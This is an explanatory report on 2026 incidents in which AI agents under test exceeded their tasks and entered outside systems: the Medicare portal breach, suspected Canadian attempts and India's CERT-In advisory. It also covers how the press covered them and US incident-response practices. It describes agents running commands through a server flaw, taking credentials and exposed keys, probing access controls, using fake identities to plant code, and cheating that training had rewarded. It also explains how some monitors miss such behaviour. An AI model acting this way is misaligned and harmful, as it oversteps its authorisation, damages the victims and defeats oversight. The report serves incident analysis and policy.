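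Newer models may be less prone to this. In a simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the later Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated.

The explanation also affects which safeguards are likely to work. If a model is only mistaken about the facts, describing the test correctly should fix the problem. Biased reasoning is harder to guard against because it can also mislead a supervisor. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour from its incidents. But another of its monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led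 it to conclude, as the model had, that the environment was simulated.

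## Australia and Canada: a confirmed breach and a suspected attempt

The Australian breach is the closest published parallel to the test-run cases in India. An AI company's agent entered another organisation's live system while working on a harmless question, and the organisation learned of it from the company. Far more is publicly known about the Australian case. The government named the company and the portal, and on 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages in parliament after a senator asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from these documents.

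### How the agent reached the files

OpenAI gives its models research questions on many subjects to teach them to find and analyse published information. In June it asked one model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was experimental, and OpenAI did not intend to release it. It ran without all the safeguards of the company's public products. These details come from OpenAI's later statement, most of which Gibson (2026) quotes in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*.

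The agent had trouble finding the figure. It first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body that publishes health statistics. At around 4 or 5 am on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal run by Services Australia. (Other accounts give the date as 18 June because it was still that day in the United States.) The portal contains non-sensitive Medicare statistics, including spending data, according to Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*.

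Visitors normally use the portal's reporting interface to request figures. The agent discovered that it could also use the interface to run commands on the server without an account or password, and did so. It read internal files and source code, wrote files to the server, and retrieved aggregate statistics and some credentials. OpenAI says the agent was looking for the spending figure throughout. That is believable, because a system's code and settings can reveal where it keeps its data, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had deleted anything or set up lasting access.

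CERT-In said the agents in India signed in with credentials that organisations had left exposed, whereas this agent found a flaw in the portal itself, which usually takes more skill. As well as reading data, it created what OpenAI called "a small test file" and read it back, a common way to check whether a server accepts files from outside. The file was apparently harmless, but a server that accepts a test file might well accept a malicious one.

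OpenAI and the government both say they have no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records. This is probably due more to what the portal contained than to how the agent behaved. The agent was looking for statistics, so it ended up on a server that held statistics, and it did not stop at the public pages or at the non-public files.

If the run was part of training, scoring only the answer may also have rewarded the break-in, as OpenAI found with cheating in other runs.

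### Three months from breach to announcement

OpenAI discovered the breach itself, during the review that followed the Hugging Face incident. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August, but the company did not tell Services Australia for another four weeks.

| Event | Date | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
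| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 29 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | about 19 September | 9 |
| Albanese announces it in New York | 23 September | 4 |

OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2:42 am on Thursday 10 September to report a "security vulnerability", and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The email went to an address where the agency collects security tips from the public. Staff found it on Friday afternoon in their daily check of the inbox, and began to validate the flaw on Monday. They confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September, and the agency notified the Australian Signals Directorate the same day.

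The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the incident until nine days after OpenAI's email, according to Information Age. Some government staff then worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

Both sides were slow, but OpenAI's delay was longer and harder to excuse. OpenAI's choice of inbox probably made the government's delay worse. Such inboxes usually receive reports of weaknesses that someone could exploit, so it makes sense for staff to check that a weakness exists before they alert anyone senior. But OpenAI was reporting an intrusion that had already happened, and it could have contacted the Australian Signals Directorate directly.

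The email also differed from what OpenAI said later. On 10 September the company wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but in its public statement at the end of the month it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have found more as it kept looking. The difference matters because an agency that believes its passwords are safe has less reason to replace them. It is also a reason for caution about the Indian cases, where CERT-In learned of the intrusions from the companies responsible.

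### Albanese's criticism and OpenAI's apology

Albanese told the United Nations General Assembly about the breach. In his first announcement, he said he did not believe the agent had accessed personal information "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reported that he called the hack "unacceptable" and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the company's slow disclosure. He was "extremely concerned", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported that an inquiry would also examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI with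 a crime.

OpenAI apologised on 28 September (29 September in Australia). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it admitted that its models had accessed government websites in unauthorised ways and that it should have responded better. It called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident" and offered to work with Australia on how developers and governments should identify and disclose such behaviour.

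The company also gave details of three other public bodies whose websites or systems its models had used in June:

- **New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research:** A model used the bureau's public crime map, which supplies visitors' browsers with credentials for requesting data. The system returned application settings, operational logs and information about the website.
- **Victorian Department of Health:** Agents found an exposed access key and used it to query the reporting system of the state's health information agency. They obtained the system's reporting settings and aggregate survey statistics.
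- **Australian Institute of Health and Welfare:** Agents downloaded aggregate statistics, all of them apparently public, partly through third-party browsing and download services. They also tried to get around access controls, without success.

OpenAI says none of this included records about individuals. The Victorian case is the most similar to what CERT-In found, because the agents used a key someone had left exposed. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of that information should have been accessible, because that depends on the health information agency's access policies. This is a fair point only if the agency meant the key for public use.

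Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the agent had "scaled the fence", according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). That description fits the Medicare portal, but it is a poor fit for the crime map, where the system itself gave out the credentials, and for the Institute of Health and Welfare, where the agents failed to get in. Hollingworth's headline had described three further government systems as "potentially compromised". By OpenAI's account, at most two could have been, and the evidence for a serious intrusion is strong only at Services Australia.

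OpenAI says it has since added network restrictions, expanded its monitoring and introduced controls to block live internet access. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, described these measures to a parliamentary committee on AI in early October and apologised again, as White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Anthropic appeared at the same hearing.

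By then Albanese had softened his tone. He called OpenAI "very constructive and open" in its dealings with the government since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). He told reporters that Australia wanted the economic and medical benefits of AI while reducing the risks, which he said had been "exposed".

### The government's review

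In September the government commissioned a "rapid review" of its arrangements for such incidents. The prime minister's department carried it out with the Australian Signals Directorate, Services Australia and several other bodies. On 10 November Albanese released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but the government did not release the findings or the report, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

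This leaves a gap in an otherwise well-documented case. The tabled correspondence shows that Services Australia independently confirmed the flaw, but OpenAI's account of what the agent did once inside is still the most detailed one available to the public. The government gave cautiously worded assurances about personal information, and the recommendations do not replace a technical account of what investigators found on the server.

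One recommendation is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover agents' cyber incidents and other misaligned behaviour. "Consider" is weaker than Bot Mutiny's headline suggests, although Albanese's acceptance makes a reporting duty more likely. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident could have removed most of the 29 days before OpenAI's email. It would not have shortened the 54 days in which OpenAI had apparently not yet found the breach, unless the law also required developers to search their records regularly.

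Another recommendation concerns options for a "failure to prevent" offence, under which a company can be guilty because it did not take adequate steps to stop the wrongdoing, even if nobody there intended it. Such an offence would matter for AI agents because hacking offences usually depend on a person's intent or knowledge. OpenAI has said the Medicare incident was unintentional, and nothing public suggests that an employee wanted the agent to break in.

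The government also plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It hopes to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. These plans are for future incidents and do not themselves penalise OpenAI for what happened in June.

### Canada's suspected attempt

In Canada, the evidence came from outside researchers at Transluce, an American AI research organisation, who had been looking for traces of agents in the public records of internet services. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on evidence from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive.

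Anyone can ask this archive to save a web page. The archive then requests the page from the original site and keeps a copy. An agent can use this feature to retrieve data from a site without contacting it directly. Its requests remain in the archive, where outsiders can examine them months later.

On 28 May and 9 June the archive captured 899 requests to the collection search of Library and Archives Canada, a federal agency. The requests related to Canadian divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen contained what Cable and colleagues call attack payloads, meaning text designed to find or exploit a weakness. The researchers describe these attempts as rudimentary and apparently unsuccessful.

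The archive's records show what someone requested, but they do not identify the sender or include an agent's reasoning. The case for an agent therefore rests on the pattern of behaviour. A family historian might use a program to collect hundreds of old divorce records, but would have little reason to add attacks or send the requests through Portugal. A criminal looking for weak government systems would have little interest in divorces from 1905. An agent struggling with an obscure research question would explain both the interest in old divorces and the methods used, and the Medicare agent behaved similarly.

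It is less certain whose agent it was. The researchers do not confidently attribute the attempt to OpenAI, but they point out that the use of the archive, the aggressive collection of obscure data and the search for weaknesses all match activity from about the same time that they had attributed to the company. OpenAI's admission that its agents used third-party browsing services in Australia slightly strengthens the case, though another company's agents could have learned the same technique.

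Transluce alerted the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, according to *“No indication” AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt* (Riehl, 2026). The centre responded publicly on 29 September, a day before the researchers published their report. Its *Statement regarding reported activity targeting Government of Canada websites* (2026) acknowledged reports of "suspected AI agent activity" and said the centre saw no indication of a compromise "at this time". The centre was still assessing the information with other government bodies.

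The centre also pointed out, correctly, that public government websites routinely receive automated and potentially malicious requests, which makes 13 failed attempts less remarkable. But this does not show whether an AI agent sent them, and the centre neither confirmed nor rejected that part of the claim. News outlets were right to attribute the claim to the researchers, as BNN Bloomberg's *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026) and 650 CKOM's *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026) did in their headlines. When India published its advisory two weeks later, the Canadian case was a suspected attempt with no known loss of data.

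### American websites and a later Canadian breach

The same researchers found stronger evidence of agent activity in the United States. On 17 June, about a day before the Medicare breach, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a Department of Education website with civil rights data about schools. This included one basic hacking attempt, which failed.

The requested data matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark that tests how well a model finds specific information online. The question is which of four states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students who reported race-related harassment or bullying. More than 10,000 requests also carried a tag that began with "oai", and 99.6% of these used a combination of search settings that fitted the question. Anyone could have added the tag, so it is weak evidence of OpenAI's involvement. The match with the benchmark is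 much stronger evidence that someone was testing or training an agent.

Transluce told the department about the hacking attempt on 25 September, and a spokesperson said the department had seen no impact on its services. Cable and colleagues also describe agents aggressively using other American government websites, including those of the White House, the Department of Justice and agencies in five states. The agents sometimes violated the sites' usage policies, but the researchers found no case in these records of agents obtaining non-public information. The American cases are therefore more like the Canadian one than the Australian breach.

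Some weeks after India's advisory, Canada confirmed a different kind of breach, in which the government suspects people used AI to attack it. The case therefore belongs with the criminal campaign in CERT-In's advisory. At the end of November the federal government said it had detected unauthorised activity on its networks over several weeks. It linked the activity to "malicious actors" using AI tools and warned that it might take public websites offline, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada detects AI-enabled cyber intrusion, may take public websites offline* (2026). *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the government confirmed a breach of NEXCOL, its export controls system. This does not confirm the earlier suspicion about Library and Archives Canada.

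## How international outlets placed India on a list

Reuters reported CERT-In's advisory on 16 October 2026, the day after it was issued. Two of the story's eight short paragraphs listed the Indian cases alongside OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, Anthropic's intrusions and the incident involving an Australian government website, for which OpenAI had apologised. CERT-In did not mention these other cases in its description of the incidents, so Reuters added the list itself. The list was reasonable, but the evidence for its entries varies a good deal, and other outlets soon added entries that fit less well.

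### How the story spread

Geo News in Pakistan published *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, says govt* (2026) at 12:19 pm local time, 25 minutes before The Straits Times in Singapore published the same Reuters text. The Express Tribune, also in Pakistan, ran the Reuters text that evening and added a social media post in which CERT-In linked to the advisory.

Russian outlets rewrote the story with stronger claims. ПРАЙМ's *ИИ-агенты впервые взломали системы некоторых компаний в Индии* (2026) claimed in its headline that AI agents had hacked some Indian companies "for the first time". A few hours later, Life.ru's *В Индии ИИ-агенты взломали системы компаний и получили доступ к секретным данным* (2026) called the data "secret" in its headline but confidential in its summary.

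All five versions, including those published in Singapore, Pakistan and Russia, are based on one Reuters text, so they do not corroborate one another. Reuters relied on CERT-In, which knew of the test runs only because AI companies had told it about them.

Two other news agencies, India's PTI and Turkey's Anadolu Agency, wrote their own accounts. Deccan Chronicle's *Autonomous AI Agents Access Live Systems of Indian Orgs* (2026) carried PTI's account and appeared in the same minute as the Geo News story. The Express Tribune's *AI agents accessed Indian computer systems without authorisation* (2026) carried Anadolu's account a day later, on Saturday. The newspaper had reported on Friday that the agents "broke into" Indian systems, but its Saturday story used the word "accessed".

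Indian newspapers also made the comparison with other countries. The Hindu's article, which Deshmukh retells in Japanese, began with Australia, saying that India had announced similar cases less than a month after the breach there became public. The Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi used a suffix in its headline to say that agents had entered Indian organisations "too".

Indian writers had started the list before India was added to it. Founding Fuel's *How Rogue AI Agents Could Blindside India*, written a month after the Hugging Face intrusion, treated such agents as a possible "black swan", a rare event that few people prepare for. Two days before the advisory, Seth went through the Australian and Canadian cases and then asked readers to "consider India". The column opened with the 6.8 million malicious hits that the government said India's election platforms withstood on counting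 day in May, but Seth called those threats conventional and distinguished them from AI agents. When CERT-In published the advisory, editors could fit it into an existing story, which helps explain how quickly the comparison appeared. It is also a reason to check how well the Indian facts fit that story.

### "Broke into"

CERT-In wrote that the agents had "reached" live systems and made "unauthorized access" to them. Reuters used "broke into", which is defensible. An agent that signs in with someone else's password has done much the same as a burglar who uses a key from under the doormat, and most people would say the burglar had broken in.

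But "broke into" also suggests that the agents overcame a defence. If a cloud role was so permissive that outsiders could read the data without signing in, they had no defence to overcome. The verb suits the Medicare portal better, because the agent there used a flaw to run commands on the server. The Reuters story doesn't mention exposed credentials, so its readers couldn't tell how little resistance the agents met. Lack of space is a poor excuse for the omission, since Kanchwala named the credentials, the public code and the cloud roles in a two-sentence summary. Of the verbs in the headlines, "accessed" is the closest to the advisory, provided that "without authorisation" goes with it.

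Reuters also made some smaller changes. Its headline says "firms" where CERT-In wrote "organizations", which can include public bodies. It left out that the records contained personal data, which most Indian readers would probably have wanted to know. It also reported that the criminals' second attacks came "at greater depth", where CERT-In wrote "at greater scale". Depth would mean that the intruders got further into a victim's systems, while scale more naturally means that they attacked more targets.

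The list may also have influenced how outlets described what the agents were doing. Reuters linked India's case to a debate about testing "models with advanced hacking abilities", and Hindustan Times wrote that the agents had strayed out of "safety tests". CERT-In mentions only research and evaluation on the internet, which could mean hacking exercises like Anthropic's or, equally, a routine question about public statistics, as in Australia.

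### "None" or "most"

Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) reported that CERT-In said "most" of the targeted companies had no idea of the breach. But CERT-In wrote that "none" of the affected organisations had detected the access, and Reuters and PTI also reported "none".

Business Standard may also have been counting the victims of the criminal campaign, some of whom evidently noticed, since they tried to repair their systems. But CERT-In gave no numbers that could establish a majority, so "most" is an error whichever group the newspaper meant. Aryan (2026) repeated the error in *Why India's Cyber Agency Is Worried About AI Agents*, published on the news site Rediff on 24 October. Aryan also wrote the Business Standard story, so the Rediff article is not a second source.

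The difference matters because "most" implies that at least one Indian organisation caught a test agent on its own, which would be evidence that ordinary monitoring can work against such agents. CERT-In reported no such success. Its finding also does not justify the claim in the same story by Rajesh Chhabra, of the cybersecurity firm Acronis, that such intrusions are "invisible to any security measures". Hugging Face, for example, detected an agent that was using stolen credentials. Ganesh Iyer, of the security firm Trellix, advised businesses later in the story to demand proof that a defensive product can spot the misuse of a valid credential, which would be pointless if no product could do so.

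### Read or taken

CERT-In wrote that the activity recorded in the test runs "involved reading business records". Reuters also used the verb "read". Pereira (2026), in *Black October Gets Worse* on the Indian technology site Sify, wrote that the agents' actions had resulted in "data exfiltration", a security term for copying data out of a network, usually to keep or sell it.

The claim of exfiltration has some basis, since the developers' transcripts probably contain some of the records. But this is an inference from how agents work, and CERT-In did not report that anyone had removed files. The word "exfiltration" also implies an intent to steal, and there is no evidence of that in the test runs.

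Pereira also wrote that the agents "executed commands, and used tools". Those words closely follow CERT-In's advisory, which opens by defining an AI agent as software capable of "issuing commands, invoking tools" and acting online for long periods. Sify appears to have turned this definition into a description of what happened on Indian servers. The resulting description sounds more like the Australian breach, in which the agent did run commands.

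### What India was first in

Reuters claimed only that the advisory was "the country's first such official account". This is well supported, because CERT-In's April warning described no specific incidents, as the OECD noted, and October was the first time the agency reported real ones.

The claim became broader as outlets repeated it. ПРАЙМ applied "first" to the hacking itself rather than to the account of it. CERT-In gave no dates, so nobody outside the agency and the companies can say when an agent first entered an Indian system, and there may well have been earlier intrusions that no company has found. A month later, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, published *What AI Agent Attacks Mean for India’s Cyberspace* (Goswamy, 2026), which introduces the case as India's "first cyber incident carried out by an AI agent rather than a human".

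That sentence could mean either the first incident or the first that India disclosed, and only the second is safe to claim. The singular is also wrong, since CERT-In had received multiple disclosures. The phrase "rather than a human" fits the test runs, where nobody had asked for the records, but not the other half of the advisory, in which people chose the victims and wanted money.

Australia's government had reported an AI agent in another organisation's systems three weeks before India's did. Hindustan Times then called that breach, of Medicare, the "first-known" breach of a government system by a rogue agent. That ranking reflects the order of announcements, and an undated Indian intrusion could be older. CERT-In does appear to be the first government body to report that agents from more than one company had entered other organisations' live systems, because it wrote of "providers" in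 the plural. The headlines missed this.

### "Black October"

The outlets differed most in how they handled the two halves of the advisory. Reuters separated them clearly, introducing the criminals with the words "in a second set of cases", and Hindustan Times devoted an explainer to the distinction. PTI put both into its opening sentence and joined them with "while", which is accurate but easy to misread. Deccan Chronicle said in the summary beneath its headline that "in every case" the incident came to light through an AI company. That is true of the test runs, but CERT-In found the criminal campaign itself.

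Pereira's article of 30 October went much further. It opens with "a rapidly escalating wave of cyberattacks" in which AI gives hackers a speed advantage, and presents India as the latest country to be caught in it. The article lists Japan first, reporting that AI-assisted attacks had hit businesses across the country and that Japan had launched an emergency response. The earlier Sify article that Pereira links to puts the toll at 14 million people and 495 businesses. Pereira adds that security professionals had named the worldwide turmoil "Black October".

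According to this account, the Japanese attackers were hackers who used AI to work faster, and nothing suggests that a developer's agent strayed from a test. The Japanese case therefore belongs with the criminal campaign in CERT-In's advisory, if it belongs in the Indian story at all. The figures come from Sify, and the toll is large enough that readers would want confirmation from a Japanese authority or a named victim before relying on them.

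After discussing Japan, the article correctly reports that developers' agents had gone beyond their tasks in test runs. The next paragraph does not distinguish those agents from the programs criminals use. Pereira writes that AI programs "are autonomously attacking live systems in India", then that cybercriminals are using "these" programs for financially motivated attacks. CERT-In did not report that the criminals had used, or had access to, the agents that AI companies were testing.

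The article's introduction also says that smaller Indian lenders had reportedly lost ₹300 crore (3 billion rupees) to cyberattacks in two months, and calls this "a frightening financial dimension" of CERT-In's warning. The losses may be real, but the introduction mentions them directly after a sentence about agents reading business records, so a reader could easily conclude that the agents under test had helped cause them.

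The name "black October" is misleading because it groups events by month. CERT-In published its report in October, but the intrusions happened earlier, on unknown dates. The Medicare breach was in June, and Anthropic's earliest known case was in January. If the providers had written to CERT-In in August, the same intrusions would not have been counted as part of a black October.

CERT-In is partly to blame, because it put both kinds of incident under one title and called the agent "the attacker" in each. A hurried journalist who followed the agency's wording would have merged them.

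In September, a briefing from the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (CAPSS), a think tank in New Delhi, had already mixed different kinds of incident. CAPSS (2026) presents its cases in a numbered series, with Anthropic's three July incidents directly after a case about attackers who used AI to write malware and deceive people. CAPSS also misdescribed one of the Anthropic incidents. It described a real organisation that had been "presented under a fictional name", as though the testers had disguised a real target, but the testers had invented a company whose name happened to match a real website.

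The business press also discussed a different kind of agent, one that a company installs for its own work. In Business Standard, Sunil Sharma of the security firm Sophos recommended giving each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible. Atul Arya, head of the technology company Blackstraw, wanted a human involved in anything "consequential or irreversible". Like Kaspersky's advice, these measures are sensible for firms that run their own agents but would not have helped the organisations in the test-run cases. All four experts in the story work for companies that sell technology or security services, which may be why its advice is mostly for customers, with very little for AI developers.

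### What is actually on the list

The lists differed between outlets. Reuters listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Australia. The Hindu wrote about Australia and mentioned Hugging Face, Seth paired Australia with Canada, and Sify began with Japan. In late November, Tewari (2026) added Britain in *Agentic AI*, a Deccan Chronicle column, citing AISI's finding that Mythos 5 had used fake identities to get malicious code into a public project. Tewari adds that when someone challenged the agent, it considered adopting a new identity.

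Put together, the entries look like this:

| Entry | Who established it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | The victim, then OpenAI | Confirmed breach |
| Medicare portal, Australia | OpenAI; the agency confirmed the flaw | Confirmed breach |
| Three other Australian public bodies | OpenAI | Company disclosure; one attempt to get past controls failed |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Anthropic | Company disclosure |
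| AISI's test, Britain | AISI, about agents it was running | Official disclosure; no known breach of an organisation |
| Library and Archives Canada | Outside researchers | Suspected attempt, apparently unsuccessful |
| Test-run cases, India | Unnamed AI companies, through CERT-In | Company disclosures in an official report |
| Criminal campaign, India | CERT-In | Official finding; deliberate misuse |
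| Attacks in Japan | Sify's reporting | Deliberate misuse, on Sify's account |

The Indian test runs are the hardest to place. Headlines ended in "government says" or "Govt", which makes the runs sound like the Australian case. CERT-In more carefully said that it had received disclosures from providers "stating that" their models had reached Indian systems. The agency did some analysis of its own, since it described how agents reused a credential, but it has published nothing comparable to Services Australia's confirmation of the flaw in its portal. Companies are unlikely to confess to intrusions that never happened, so there is little reason to doubt that the intrusions took place. The details are less certain, because a company may understate what its agents read or may not know.

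### Whether the reports form one trend

The best argument for a trend is that agents from at least two developers behaved the same way in tests designed by separate teams. They took a permissible task and, without being told to, pursued it into systems they were not authorised to enter, and the victim usually found out after everyone else involved. AISI's test is particularly good evidence because AISI ran models from two companies under the same conditions, and both exceeded their permitted limits. OpenAI's explanation, that training had rewarded cheating, could apply to any company that trains agents in a similar way. If it does, the number of incidents will grow as developers connect more runs to the internet, even if each run is no more dangerous than before.

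India's report strengthens this argument a little, because it involves more than one provider and several organisations in a country where nobody had reported such cases before. It would strengthen the argument much more if one of the providers turned out to be neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, since the failure would then extend beyond the two companies that dominate the list.

The rush of reports between July and October mostly reflects when people looked for breaches. The Hugging Face breach prompted a review in which OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion. OpenAI's announcement then led Anthropic to search its own transcripts, where it found cases going back months. CERT-In writes that the Indian cases also emerged from providers' internal reviews, which may have been the same ones. New searches can raise the number of recorded cases even if breaches have not become more frequent, and much of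 the list could have come about this way.

The known rates don't show a rise either. Anthropic searched 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access and found four incidents across seven runs, or about one run in 1.3 million. In AISI's test, the rate was 10 runs out of 122, or one in 12, though AISI also counted milder actions. Rates this far apart show that the type of test matters a great deal, so the number of reports could increase just because developers were running more of the risky type.

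Some incidents may also have been counted twice. The Indian cases could include some of the small account intrusions that OpenAI announced in July without naming the services or their countries. The Hindu found no public statement by a leading AI company that mentioned Indian systems, so outsiders can neither confirm nor rule out the overlap.

It is fair to group the test-run cases as one kind of failure, and Canada may be another example. Calling them a growing trend requires knowing when the intrusions happened and how many runs could have led to one, and neither is public for India. The attacks in Japan and the criminal campaign in India may be part of a different trend, in which agents do what the people running them want.

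## How other governments responded

No foreign government or agency appears to have commented publicly on India's disclosure. CERT-In did not name the providers or say which countries they were from, so no government was under pressure to explain what its companies' agents had done in India. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia all issued guidance on AI agents in 2026, but for reasons unrelated to India's disclosure.

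On 16 October, a day after CERT-In's advisory, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for dealing with agents that exceed their tasks during training or testing. The document is very unlikely to be a reply to the advisory, since the three agencies would have had to write and agree it overnight. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, connects it to the incidents of the summer, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from testing environments and hacked real organisations.

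When news outlets listed similar incidents alongside the Indian cases, they left out Google and Meta. Johnson links to a Wall Street Journal report that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, and to an NPR report of a breach by Meta's AI during security testing. The failure therefore extends beyond OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes it more likely that the cause is how the whole industry trains and tests agents. It also means more companies could have been behind the disclosures to CERT-In.

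According to Johnson, many researchers at these companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. They are guessing how many escapes monitoring missed. Anthropic found only four serious incidents in all its searches, so the total could be in the thousands only if records elsewhere were far worse or "escape" were defined much more loosely.

### What counts as an incident

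The three agencies are the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the closest American counterpart to CERT-In. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI, a term Johnson says the US government now prefers. The term does not imply superhuman ability here. The agencies define an SI agent much as others define an AI agent.

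*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) uses the press's word "rogue", but the agencies' term is "SI control incident". An agent causes one when it takes significant "uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task, or the measures that keep humans in control. These limits can be "explicit or implicit", so an agent can cause an incident without breaking a stated rule. None of Anthropic's four prompts stated which systems were part of the exercise, but a hacking exercise with a practice target implies that other people's systems are off limits, so a developer could not use this definition to argue that the agents had broken no rule.

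The agencies call an action uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. This excludes attacks that a criminal orders an agent to carry out, and actions an agent takes because of a prompt injection, since the agencies treat the hidden text as an instruction. The definition therefore covers only agents that exceed their task. CERT-In's advisory would have been harder to misread if it had made the same distinction.

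The agencies also distinguish a control incident, where an AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, where a computer system or information is the target. The Indian test-run cases were both, since the AI company had a control incident and the Indian organisation had a cybersecurity incident, which it did not notice. A control incident need not involve hacking. An agent might make a payment, operate machinery or contact outsiders without permission. The messages that agents sent to GitHub users in AISI's test would probably count as control incidents.

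The agencies list a severity score as future work. They define a near-miss as an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. Until companies share a severity scale, one may report an incident where another records a near-miss, so comparing their totals will be of little use.

### The ten practices, from preparation to reporting

The practices in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though companies that deploy such agents may also apply them. Hale identifies pre-release models and models with reduced safeguards as a particular concern. The agents that entered Hugging Face and the Medicare portal fit that description.

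| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Limiting and shutting down unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Sharing information publicly |

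Several of the preparation measures would have addressed specific failures from the summer. Under these measures, developers should tell an agent clearly what its task covers and what is out of bounds, which Anthropic's testers had not done. They should also restrict communication between agents to intended channels and, where possible, use infrastructure only once. If OpenAI had discarded its shared package service after each run, it would also have deleted the notes that agents left there.

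The agencies recommend limiting agents' network access to a strict list of approved destinations where possible, which is close to CERT-In's "default-deny" rule. They add that developers should route any access an agent needs through a monitored gateway, which can also track what the agent does on approved sites. In principle, such a gateway could have caught the commands that OpenAI's agent sent to the Medicare portal, but it would have had to distinguish them from visitors' requests for statistics, which go through the same interface.

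The three government agencies also advise developers to design their controls on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Now that this advice is in writing, a developer will find it harder to call the next intrusion unforeseeable. Although the practices are voluntary, this could matter in a lawsuit over whether a company took reasonable care.

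The agencies want companies to run incident drills and give outsiders a way to report incidents. This would help researchers like those at Transluce, who found traces of agents in a public archive. It would help less if victims cannot tell whose agent was responsible, as Hugging Face could not, or have not noticed anything, as the Indian organisations had not.

Companies should also work with independent external auditors. Johnson reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't hire established incident-response firms. Those firms know more about reconstructing break-ins, but much of the useful evidence on the Hugging Face case concerned why the agents acted as they did, which few conventional security firms have experience investigating.

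Johnson also writes that the agencies caution against relying only on other AI systems to monitor and restrain a model under test. In the sentence quoted in support, the agencies ask only that developers have both humans and AI systems test the controls before using them. The broader concern is still reasonable. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because people cannot read so much data. Under Practice 4, developers should check their monitors, as Anthropic did when it found that one of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack.

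Companies should have "shut down policies" that set out when to take a model or test offline. Such a policy could have helped OpenAI's staff in June, when they let a test continue despite an alarm. With a rule agreed beforehand, whoever is on duty doesn't have to decide alone whether an alarm justifies stopping an expensive run.

At the recovery stage, the agencies want developers to verify containment before restarting. They also want executives, once briefed on the risks, to be more involved in decisions to pause or resume. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests in July, a day before the escape. An executive's approval might have led someone to ask whether OpenAI had checked the whole sandbox or only repaired the parts that had already failed, though it would not have revealed the unknown flaw.

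### Whether a foreign victim would be told

Under Practice 8, developers coordinate with "affected parties". Neither that phrase nor the definition of an incident is limited to Americans, so an Indian organisation should hear from any American developer that follows the practices. Practice 9, "Notify Government", is less helpful to India because it comes from three US agencies and most naturally refers to the American government. An American company could follow both practices without telling CERT-In, leaving it to learn of the intrusion from the victim.

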